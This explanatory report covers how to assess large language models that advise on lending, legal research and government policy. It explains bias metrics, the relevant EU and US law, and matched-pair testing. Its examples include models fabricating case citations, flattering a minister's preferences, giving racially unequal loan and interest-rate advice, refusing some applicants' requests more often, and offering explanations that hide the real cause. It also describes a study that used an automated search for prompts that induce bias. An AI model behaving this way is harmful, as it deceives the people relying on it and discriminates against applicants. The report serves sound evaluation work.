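# Assessing bias, misleading output and opacity in large language models that advise on finance, law and public administration

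## How language models give advice, and three ways the advice can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language. It is trained on very large amounts of writing and produces text one word fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Banks, lawyers, judges and government offices now use LLMs to look things up, summarize long files and draft documents, and sometimes to suggest what to do about a loan application, a lawsuit or a policy. Some of that advice affects who gets credit, how a court hears a case or what a ministry tells its minister. Anyone who approves a model for this work has to judge whether its advice treats people equally, whether its statements are true, and whether anyone can find out what led to an answer. Because of how the models produce text, the wording of an answer is not enough to judge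 any of these.

### How a model produces an answer

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over web pages, books, court opinions and other text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote.

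A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor adviser, so developers train it further. They train it to imitate good answers, adjust its weights to favour answers that human raters or other models prefer, and reward correct results on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. This training makes models far more useful and more often right. It also makes their answers reflect the raters' preferences, and raters sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them or sounds confident.

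When a user sends a question, the software computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model is choosing the last word of a loan recommendation and scores "approve" at 2, "refuse" at 1 and "refer" at 0. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. If the same application were submitted a hundred times, the model would therefore refuse it about 24 times at T = 1 and 12 times at T = 0.5. Each answer is one random draw, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so every submission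 should end in approval. Even then, a commercial service may give varying answers, because rounding errors differ with the load on the servers and because providers update models without changing their names.

The same mechanism explains why fluency is not evidence of truth. "The tenant has 14 days to appeal" and "the tenant has 28 days to appeal" are equally good English. The model gives the right number nearly all the probability when its training text states the rule often and consistently. If the rule is obscure, local or recent, the model may spread the probability over several numbers, and it states whichever one it selects in the same confident prose. Models sometimes express doubt, but that is generated text too, and its reliability needs testing. Many professional products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question. This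 can supply the right passage, but the model can still misstate it.

### What banks, lawyers, courts and governments use the models for

How much harm a bad answer can do depends on what the model is used for. It may find information, such as a statute or a contract clause, summarise material the user already has, or recommend a course of action and leave the choice to a person. It may also make the decision itself, so that its output takes effect without anyone approving the individual case.

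Lawyers use the models mostly to research, review and summarise. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 80% of the legal professionals who used generative AI (systems that produce new text or images, including LLMs) used it for research, 74% for document review, 73% for summaries and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, but the State Bar of Texas, which has less at stake, also found that research was the most common use, at 53%. Its *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that AI use among the state's attorneys rose from 30% to 62% in two years. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, a general product, and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. In 2025, all 40 large firms that gave details for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026)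 used specialised legal tools.

Judges are adopting AI more slowly. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was again the most common use (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). These shares are rough because only 22% of the judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges trying the tools on jury instructions and on questions to ask at hearings. It also describes a magistrate judge who researched a point with AI in the middle of a hearing, when there is little time to check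 an answer.

British financial firms let AI recommend far more often than they let it decide. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported in October that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and that generative AI made up 56% of the systems they listed. A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Eighty per cent used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within fixed rules, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

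In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of institutions had AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. That figure covers AI of every type, not just LLMs, and Thomson Reuters gives credit scoring as an example of the older, pattern-finding type. LLMs also handle tasks that support credit scoring. In *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, Bagattini, Brière and colleagues list extracting figures from bank statements and tax forms, and turning company filings into signals to buy or sell. Their list comes from a workshop of 38 experts in June 2024, when most uses were still internal to the firm.

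The broadest count of government use is the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which covers 36 countries, excluding the United States and Germany, in 2023 and 2024. Generative AI supported public servants in tasks such as drafting and searching in 56% of these countries, wrote reports or summaries to inform decisions in 42%, and helped draft policy documents in 36%. Use has grown quickly. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 US agencies listed 3,611 uses of all types of AI for 2025. In New Zealand, the count doubled to 545 in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Generative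 AI was the most common technology, and policy work was among the common uses.

An experiment in child welfare shows why the roles need separate assessment. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that feared it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. They used Llama 3.1, an LLM that the agency could run on its own machines, to find caseworkers' notes relevant to the goals in each family's service plan. The output could help workers notice progress or gaps, but it missed the case developments that only a trained social worker's judgement would pick up, which is where the staff would have wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. Even so, a model's success at finding notes that mention a goal is weak evidence that it can judge whether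 a family still needs supervision.

In practice, the roles also overlap. A summary that omits an applicant's explanation for a missed payment biases the resulting decision. A recommendation that staff accept without reading is in effect a decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking "automation bias". Evaluators therefore have to find out how people use the model's output.

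### Biased, misleading and opaque advice

Advice is *biased* when it differs systematically between groups of people in a way that the task does not justify. For example, a bank might ask a model about two small-business loan applications with identical accounts. The advice is biased if the model usually recommends approval when the applicant is named Emily, but usually recommends asking for a guarantor when the applicant is named Lakisha. A single pair of differing answers would not be enough to show bias, because the difference could come from randomness in how the model generates answers.

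*Misleading* advice gives the reader a false belief about something that matters to the decision. For example, a solicitor asks whether a client can still appeal, and the model replies that the limit is 28 days and cites a case in support. The limit is actually 14 days, and the case does not exist. An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

Advice is *opaque* when the people who rely on it or are affected by it cannot find out what produced it. Suppose a benefits office asks a model whether to investigate a claim. The model recommends an investigation and gives irregular income as the reason, but it doesn't flag claims with the same income pattern from another district. The postcode changed the recommendation, and the explanation doesn't mention it. A model generates its explanations token by token, like the rest of its text, so a plausible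 reason may have little to do with what produced the result. Commercial secrecy also makes advice harder to trace. DIGIT reported that 34% of respondents to the British survey named limited transparency into outside suppliers' systems as a constraint on using them.

A single answer can fail in all three ways. If the postcode in the benefits example correlates with ethnicity, the false explanation also hides a bias. But a model can also treat everyone equally and still get the law wrong, or be accurate but impossible to explain, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

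### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. *Unequal treatment* means a different result for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, as with Emily and Lakisha if their names signal only race. *Unequal effect* means that a rule applied alike to everyone burdens one group more than another. For example, if a model advises refusing anyone who has lived at their current address for less than three years, and 40% of recent immigrants fail that rule against 10% of other applicants, the rule excludes recent immigrants four times as often even though it doesn't consider origin. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, while British and European lawyers apply somewhat different tests and call them direct and indirect discrimination.

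To find unequal treatment, an evaluator changes only the attribute and checks whether the answer changes. The rule about addresses would pass that test, so finding unequal effect requires comparing results across a realistic population. Removing the "sex" or "ethnicity" box from a form guarantees neither equal treatment nor equal effect, because LLMs read free text, where a first name, a school, a turn of phrase or membership of a women's sports club can reveal the same information.

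### Where an inequality comes from

The common claim that a model "amplifies" the prejudices of its training data is stronger than the claim that its advice is unequal, and it needs more evidence. Suppose that in the training text lenders refuse 20 of every 100 applicants from one group and 10 of every 100 similar applicants from another. A model that also refuses 20 and 10 *reproduces* the inequality. One that refuses 30 and 10 *amplifies* it, meaning that it enlarges the inequality. If lenders in the text refused 10 from each group and the model refused 16 and 10, the model would have *introduced* an inequality that the text did not contain.

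A model can enlarge a bias in its training text through its sampling rule alone. Suppose lenders ask for a guarantor in 60% of the relevant passages about one group of applicants and 40% of those about another. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly and runs at temperature zero will ask everyone in the first group for a guarantor and no one in the second, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. Likely sources of new inequalities include raters' preferences in later training, an instruction the bank wrote, and overcorrection of an old bias.

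To show that a model reproduces or amplifies an inequality in its training text, an evaluator has to measure the gap in both the text and the model's advice on the same scale. The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. If the refusal rates for two groups are 20% and 10% in the text and 10% and 4% in the advice, the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 6, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. Showing that the model introduced the inequality is harder still, because the evaluator must prove that the gap was absent from the training text, and outsiders can seldom inspect the training text of a commercial model.

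There are partial substitutes. Researchers can train a small model on text with a known gap and examine its output, which demonstrates a mechanism but does not prove that it operates in the product on sale. If a developer supplies versions from before and after a stage of training, a gap that appears only in the later version points to that stage. A lender can also compare the model's advice with its own past decisions. This comparison ignores the training text, but from it the lender can learn whether the model would make things better or worse than they are now, which is often what the lender needs to know. Without any such baseline, the evaluator should say only that the advice is unequal. The origin of the inequality matters to whoever has to repair the fault, although it makes no difference to the person refused a loan.

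### Why these fields are demanding

In finance, law and public administration, the law often requires institutions to treat people equally, act on true grounds and give reasons that the person affected can contest, though the exact duties vary by country and by decision. Institutions owe these duties to each person, so being right on average is not enough. If a model gives sound advice in 97 of 100 benefit cases, the other three claimants are still entitled to a correct decision. To challenge a wrong decision, they need to know the grounds on which the office acted, and the explanation a model generates with its answer may not include them, even if it is fluent.

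Public institutions had few procedures for this when the OECD collected its data. Of the 36 countries, 14 required a risk assessment before a government body used an AI system, 11 audited systems afterwards, and eight had a channel for citizens to comment or complain.

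## Setting the standard before testing: the decision, the people affected and the law

An assessor whose institution has no set procedure can start by writing a short description of what the model will do, whom a wrong answer could harm, how anyone would notice the error, and what the model replaces. This should be done before anyone tests the model, because an assessor who has already seen that it summarises well but reasons badly may be tempted to define the task as summarising.

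### What the document has to settle

The description of the task has to be narrow enough to test, such as "Read the application, three months of bank statements and the applicant's letter, then recommend approval, refusal or referral to an underwriter" rather than "Support for mortgage lending". The document also specifies the model's version, the bank's instructions to it, the temperature setting and any documents it can search, because changing any of these can change the answers. It records who acts on the output and what else that person sees. An underwriter with the whole file and 40 minutes can catch mistakes that one with a single paragraph and four minutes cannot, even if both have the right to overrule the model.

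The people a wrong answer could harm, such as mortgage applicants, are often not the people using the model. The assessor should list the groups that discrimination law protects, and also people whose circumstances make the task harder, such as applicants with several employers, those paid in cash, and those writing in a second language. A model may do worse on their files for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

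Some errors come to light only if someone checks for them. When a bank lends to someone who cannot repay, it eventually sees missed payments, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, that person borrows elsewhere or does not buy a home, and the bank's records show nothing wrong. A bank that judged its model by defaults alone would miss every wrongful refusal, and each correction it made would push the model towards refusing more people. The assessor therefore has to plan a check for errors that no later event would expose. For example, an underwriter could decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations.

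### Comparing the model with what it replaces

Suppose a model misreads the applicant's income in 3% of files. If the bank's clerks misread it in 6%, rejecting the model as unreliable keeps the worse procedure, but if they misread it in 1%, adopting the model triples the errors. The assessor therefore needs the error rate of the existing procedure, measured on the same files and with the same definition of an error. Few institutions will already have that figure, so someone usually has to measure it.

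Past lending decisions are a poor standard for testing the model. A model that agrees with the bank's underwriters in 95% of cases may also have copied their mistakes. Repayment records are better evidence, but they exist only for applicants whom the bank accepted. For the rest, experienced underwriters can independently review a sample, and the bank can treat cases where they disagree as unsettled.

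The existing procedure may also be a formula. Many lenders use a scorecard, which adds up fixed points for income, debts and payment history. It gives the same file the same score every time, and the lender can see how many points each item contributed. An LLM that replaces a scorecard has to match that consistency, so it isn't enough to show that the LLM is more consistent than a human underwriter. Sometimes the model replaces nothing. If a ministry starts to get LLM-written briefs on minor questions that nobody used to research, the fair comparison is with a decision made without a brief.

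A model that does no worse than human decision-makers on average can still leave some applicants worse off. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Human underwriters get 10% of each group wrong, making 100 errors. The model gets 6% of the majority and 20% of the minority wrong, making 74 errors (54 + 20). It reduces total errors by about a quarter but doubles the minority's error rate.

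A model can also repeat the same mistake at every institution that uses it. Suppose the underwriters at two banks each wrongly refuse 4% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good applicant who applies to both banks has a 0.16% chance (0.04 × 0.04) of being refused by both. Suppose both banks then adopt the same model, which wrongly refuses only 3%. If it refuses the same people at each bank, 3% of good applicants can't get a loan from either, almost 19 times as many as before. The real difference would be smaller, because underwriters share some habits and a model's answers vary, but a lower error rate at each bank does not guarantee that fewer good applicants go without a loan.

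A model may also make new kinds of error, which an institution's checks were not designed to catch. A junior lawyer may misread a case but seldom invents one, so a supervising partner may check the argument without checking that the cases exist. Some duties also apply regardless of how the previous procedure performed. A bank that refuses an applicant because of race breaks the law even if its previous procedure discriminated more often.

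### Three cases

Three imagined uses show how the document changes with the task. In each, a person receives the model's output and decides what to do with it.

| | Screening mortgage applications | Drafting a legal research memo | Preparing a policy brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read the file and recommend approval, refusal or referral | Find and explain the law on whether a tenant can still appeal against eviction | Summarise studies and 300 consultation replies on capping rent rises, and set out the options |
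| Who acts on it | An underwriter | A solicitor | Officials, then the minister |
| Who can be harmed | Applicants, and the bank if loans fail | The tenant, the solicitor and a court that relies on the memo | Tenants and landlords, who may never see the brief |
| How an error would surface | Bad loans through missed payments; wrongful refusals only through a planned check | When an opponent or judge looks up a case, or the court rejects the appeal as late | Perhaps never, because many other things affect rents |
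| What the model replaces | A scorecard and a junior underwriter's first reading | A junior lawyer with a legal database | An analyst's brief |

For the mortgage model, the most serious faults are unequal treatment and unequal effect. The next most serious are misread facts, such as a one-off bonus counted as regular pay, and stated reasons that did not produce the recommendation. Such reasons may lead a refused applicant to try to fix the wrong problem. An assessor can measure these faults statistically because the bank processes many similar files and the model gives one of three answers for each.

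The legal memo is most likely to fail on truth. The model may cite a case that does not exist (a fabricated citation) or a real case that does not support its statement (an unsupported claim). It may also apply a rule that parliament has since changed, or leave out a judgment that defeats the client's argument. The omission is the hardest of these errors to catch, because checking every citation in the memo will not reveal a missing one. Bias matters less here, but it could enter if the solicitor also asked how believable the tenant would be as a witness.

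The policy brief is most likely to mislead through what it stresses or leaves out. The model might give six paragraphs to landlords' objections and one to tenants' replies, present a disputed forecast as settled, or drop an option. It might also favour the policy that the minister's office seemed to want in its request, a tendency called sycophancy. The model might give less weight to replies written in poor English or by hand, which would bias the brief against the people who sent them. There is no single correct brief to score against, so the ministry has to decide in advance what a fair one must contain.

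### EU law: the AI Act's high-risk uses

The document should also record which laws apply, because some of them require an assessment and set its minimum content. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to uses it lists as "high-risk". Those uses include judging who is eligible for essential public benefits, evaluating people's creditworthiness, and helping judicial authorities research the law and apply it to a case.

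The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank could therefore introduce a mortgage model in November 2027 and run it unchanged without meeting the duties. The exemption may not last long for an LLM, because suppliers often replace their models and a replacement could count as a significant change.

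The Act applies to advice as well as to decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify a system by the purpose its supplier intends. A system can still be high-risk if a person makes the final decision. A supplier can claim an exemption if the system does a narrow procedural task, prepares material for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their finances automatically. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work between components. If one component extracts figures and another turns them into a recommendation, the Commission would treat the two as one system.

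The three cases differ under these rules. *AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, reports that the draft counts mortgages as an essential service, so the mortgage model is high-risk. A model that assesses only companies is not high-risk. The European Commission says this holds even when the bank checks the owner's credit to back a company loan. For the legal memo, the classification depends on the intended reader, since a research tool is high-risk if it is meant for judges but not if it is meant for solicitors. The policy brief is not on the list, although a model that used similar material to decide who receives housing benefit would be.

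The supplier of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and state how accurate it is. Public bodies, and private firms that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, must assess the effect of such a system on fundamental rights before they first use it. That assessment covers how they will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. An assessor who has written the document described above will already have much of this information.

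The Act does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and the technical standards that should provide the detail are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on suppliers' quality management. A supplier that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but no such standard yet exists for testing bias or accuracy.

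An assessor comparing results across ethnic or religious groups needs to know who belongs to them, but European privacy law restricts the use of that information. The 2026 amendments widened an exception for bias testing, which used to cover only suppliers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as suppliers and users of other AI. The European Parliament and Council require anyone relying on the exception to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, limit access to the data, and delete it afterwards. They also may not give the data to other parties, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. For uses that are not high-risk, the exception permits bias testing but does not require it.

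EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and it can also treat advice as such a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be one if the lender draws strongly on the score.

### US credit law: the 2026 change on unequal effect

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. It does not list AI uses or prescribe a test, but the ban covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so a bank is as responsible for a refusal that a model recommended as for one that an underwriter decided on.

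Until July 2026, the regulation under the Act also recognised claims of unequal effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, removed them in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action as well as its motive. The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute has no such language. The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, including a Senate report that left courts free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gives the text more weight. It also argues that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent.

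Most of the roughly 64,500 comments to the CFPB opposed the change. Many opponents argued that the Act's text, history and purpose support claims of unequal effect, and that these claims matter more as lenders adopt AI. The last point has some force, because a bank that does not intend to discriminate may still use an LLM whose recommendations disadvantage one group, and a law aimed at intent has difficulty addressing such cases.

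The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question for credit, and it remains unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn parts of the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

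Federal enforcement has already changed. In spring 2026, the CFPB told Congress that it had stopped using unequal effect in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, had stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effect (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

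A mortgage lender still has good reason to test for unequal effect. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed claims of unequal effect under it. The CFPB's rule cannot change that ruling. Borrowers also have up to five years to sue under the credit statute, so a court that rejects the CFPB's reading of that statute could apply its own reading to loans that banks are making now. The housing law does not cover car loans, so the rule removes more of the legal risk for them, at least until the courts decide.

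### Government agencies and state laws

The White House budget office (OMB) set rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A use is "high-impact" if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit or public services. A recommendation that officials normally follow seems to meet the "principal basis" test, while a search tool that finds one document among many does not seem to. Agencies had a year to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. The standards include testing under realistic conditions before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal.

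A policy brief would rarely meet that definition. A second OMB memorandum, from December 2025, is more relevant to the typical faults of such briefs. It requires agencies that buy LLMs to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts, whether or not the use is high-impact.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making explicitly covers advice, because it applies to technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of federal officials who make administrative decisions about people or businesses. Before launch, the department must complete a questionnaire that rates the system's impact at one of four levels, and test the system's data for unintended bias. From the second level up, it must also obtain an expert review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The directive would cover a model that recommends whether to investigate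 a benefit claim, but not one that drafts a brief on rent policy, because the brief does not contribute to a decision about a particular client. OMB and Canada's Treasury Board can amend these documents without new legislation, so an assessor should check the current versions.

American states differ on whether their AI laws cover systems that only give advice. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions on lending, housing, legal services and essential government services. It required organisations using them to assess the risk of discrimination every year. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers then took up proposals to replace it. An assessor therefore can't rely on the 2024 text to establish a lender's present duties, and needs to confirm the current wording and start date.

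California's privacy regulator adopted narrower rules in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks collect from loan applicants, because a federal financial-privacy law already governs it.

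## Testing decisions about people with matched pairs

An assessor can test whether a mortgage model treats applicants differently because of their race by submitting the same application twice, once under a name common among White Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans, and comparing the answers. Economists ran such matched-pair tests on employers long before LLMs existed. In a 2004 study, two economists sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, but a model that starts each request afresh has no memory of the previous one, so the two applications can be identical except for the name.

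### Building the pairs

The assessor first chooses the files, which may be real or invented. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took 1,000 real applications from public US mortgage records and added invented credit scores because those records omit the real ones. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, simulated 197 applicants from the averages and correlations in real data, because listing every combination of income, debt and loan size would have included many implausible applicants. Either kind of set needs enough borderline cases. An applicant with excellent or hopeless finances gets the same answer under any name, so a biased model could pass a test made up of such files.

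The next choice is which attribute to change. Stating the applicant's race gives the clearest signal, but few lenders would show that information to a model. A name is more realistic but less precise. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute, and a name chosen to signal race may also suggest class, age or religion. Cook and Kazinnik ran into this problem when they signalled race through the applicant's university, comparing Howard, a historically Black university, with Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Mormon church. Any difference in the answers could therefore reflect religion as well as race. Using many names for each group at least keeps one unusual name from deciding the result.

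The assessor keeps everything except the name fixed and matched to the planned use, including the model version, instructions, order of facts and temperature. At temperature zero, most differences within a pair come from the name. If the bank will run the model at a higher temperature, the assessor has to submit each file several times to separate the effect of the name from chance.

The assessor should also count the requests that the model does not answer. In the test by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answered almost every request about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. An assessor who discarded the unanswered requests would miss a difference in treatment, since a bank would have to process those applications some other way.

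### Counting the pairs that disagree

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, using 15 names associated with Black Americans and 15 associated with White Americans. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. They gave the applications to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They restricted it to two answers, approve or deny, and took the one with the higher score instead of sampling at random.

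Gemma approved 27.27% of applications under the White names and 27.13% under the Black names. The full count was:

| | Approved under the Black name | Denied under the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved under the White name** | 397 | 12 |
| **Denied under the White name** | 10 | 1,081 |

In 1,478 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. The other 22 are *discordant pairs*, in which the model decided differently for the two members. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name. McNemar's test calculates the probability that 22 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

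Let b be the number of pairs approved only under the White name and c the number approved only under the Black name. Here b = 12 and c = 10. The chance that 22 fair tosses produce a split of 12 to 10 or anything more uneven, in either direction, is 0.83. This is the p-value. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result gives no evidence of a gap. With many discordant pairs, a common approximation is

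χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which is significant at that level if it exceeds 3.84. For Gemma it is 1/22, or about 0.05. With 22 discordant pairs, the split would have had to reach 17 to 5 before the exact test called it significant.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If Tripathy and Buckmann had given the White names to 1,500 applicants and the Black names to 1,500 different ones, chance differences between the two groups' finances would have made the gap harder to measure. The margin of error on the gap would have been about 3.2 percentage points either way, instead of about 0.6 with pairs.

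### What a null result excludes

A p-value of 0.83 does not mean that the model is 83% likely to be fair, or that the gap is zero. It is more useful to know how large a gap could have escaped the test. To work this out, give each pair a score of +1 if the model approved only the White name, −1 if it approved only the Black name, and 0 if the decisions agreed. The average score is the gap in approval rates:

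(b − c) / n = (12 − 10) / 1,500 = 0.13 percentage points.

The squared score is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of pairs to another:

SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(22 − 0.003) / 1,500 = 0.31 percentage points.

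The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.13, from about −0.5 to +0.75 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a small advantage for either group, but not with a large one. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that American lenders denied minority applicants 1 to 2 points more often than White applicants after allowing for the risk factors they could observe. They attribute at least part of that gap to risk factors they could not observe directly. The interval for Gemma excludes a gap of 1 to 2 points but not one of 0.7 points, which would mean 700 fewer approvals for every 100,000 Black applicants.

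The interval also depends on the application files used. Gemma refused both members of 72% of the pairs, whereas lenders approved 92% of the real applications that Bowen and colleagues sampled. A bank with mostly borderline applicants could see more decisions change with the name. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but the same 30 names recur throughout, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

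An assessor can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the usual 5% level, the test needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × D / g²

pairs, where D is the share of pairs that are discordant. At Gemma's rate of 1.5%, detecting a gap of half a percentage point takes about 4,600 pairs. If random variation in the answers raised the share to 10%, it would take more than 31,000.

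Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for smaller effects. They compared the margin between Gemma's scores for "approve" and "deny", which could shift without changing the decision, and found no meaningful difference between the names. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, two other downloadable models, also treated the names alike, although the names left traces in all three models' internal computations.

Changing a model's instructions was enough to produce a racial gap in loan approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model to search for instructions that would lower approvals under Black names and leave those under White names roughly unchanged. One instruction it found was to favour applicants whose careers and neighbourhoods resembled those of the lender's most stable past customers. The instruction mentioned neither race nor names, yet with it Gemma approved 15.6% of 500 new applications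 under White names and 7.8% of the same applications under Black names. The search was designed to find harmful wording, so this is not what a typical prompt would do. But a bank could write a similar instruction in good faith, and a test of its old prompt would not reveal the problem.

### What the tests have found since 2024

The first large test on mortgages found harsher treatment of Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues gave each of 1,000 applications three credit scores and, at each score, labelled the applicant once as Black and once as White. In April 2024 they sent the resulting 6,000 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant as Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering the credit score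 by 120 points. The approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low scores.

Approval results varied across seven other models. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of each group. The smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 approved everyone, so no gap could appear. But all eight models, including those with no approval gap, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. An assessor should therefore test every output that the bank will use, because a test of approvals alone can miss a difference in interest rates.

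Race had a smaller effect when the model had to infer it. A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), replaced the racial label with names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as White. The approval gap for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 8.5 points to 1.3, and the interest-rate gap from 35 basis points to 10. The standard error in slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), which have the same title, gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.3 points for the 1.3-point approval gap. This overlaps slightly with the interval for Gemma, so the two studies conflict less than the labels "bias" and "no bias" would suggest.

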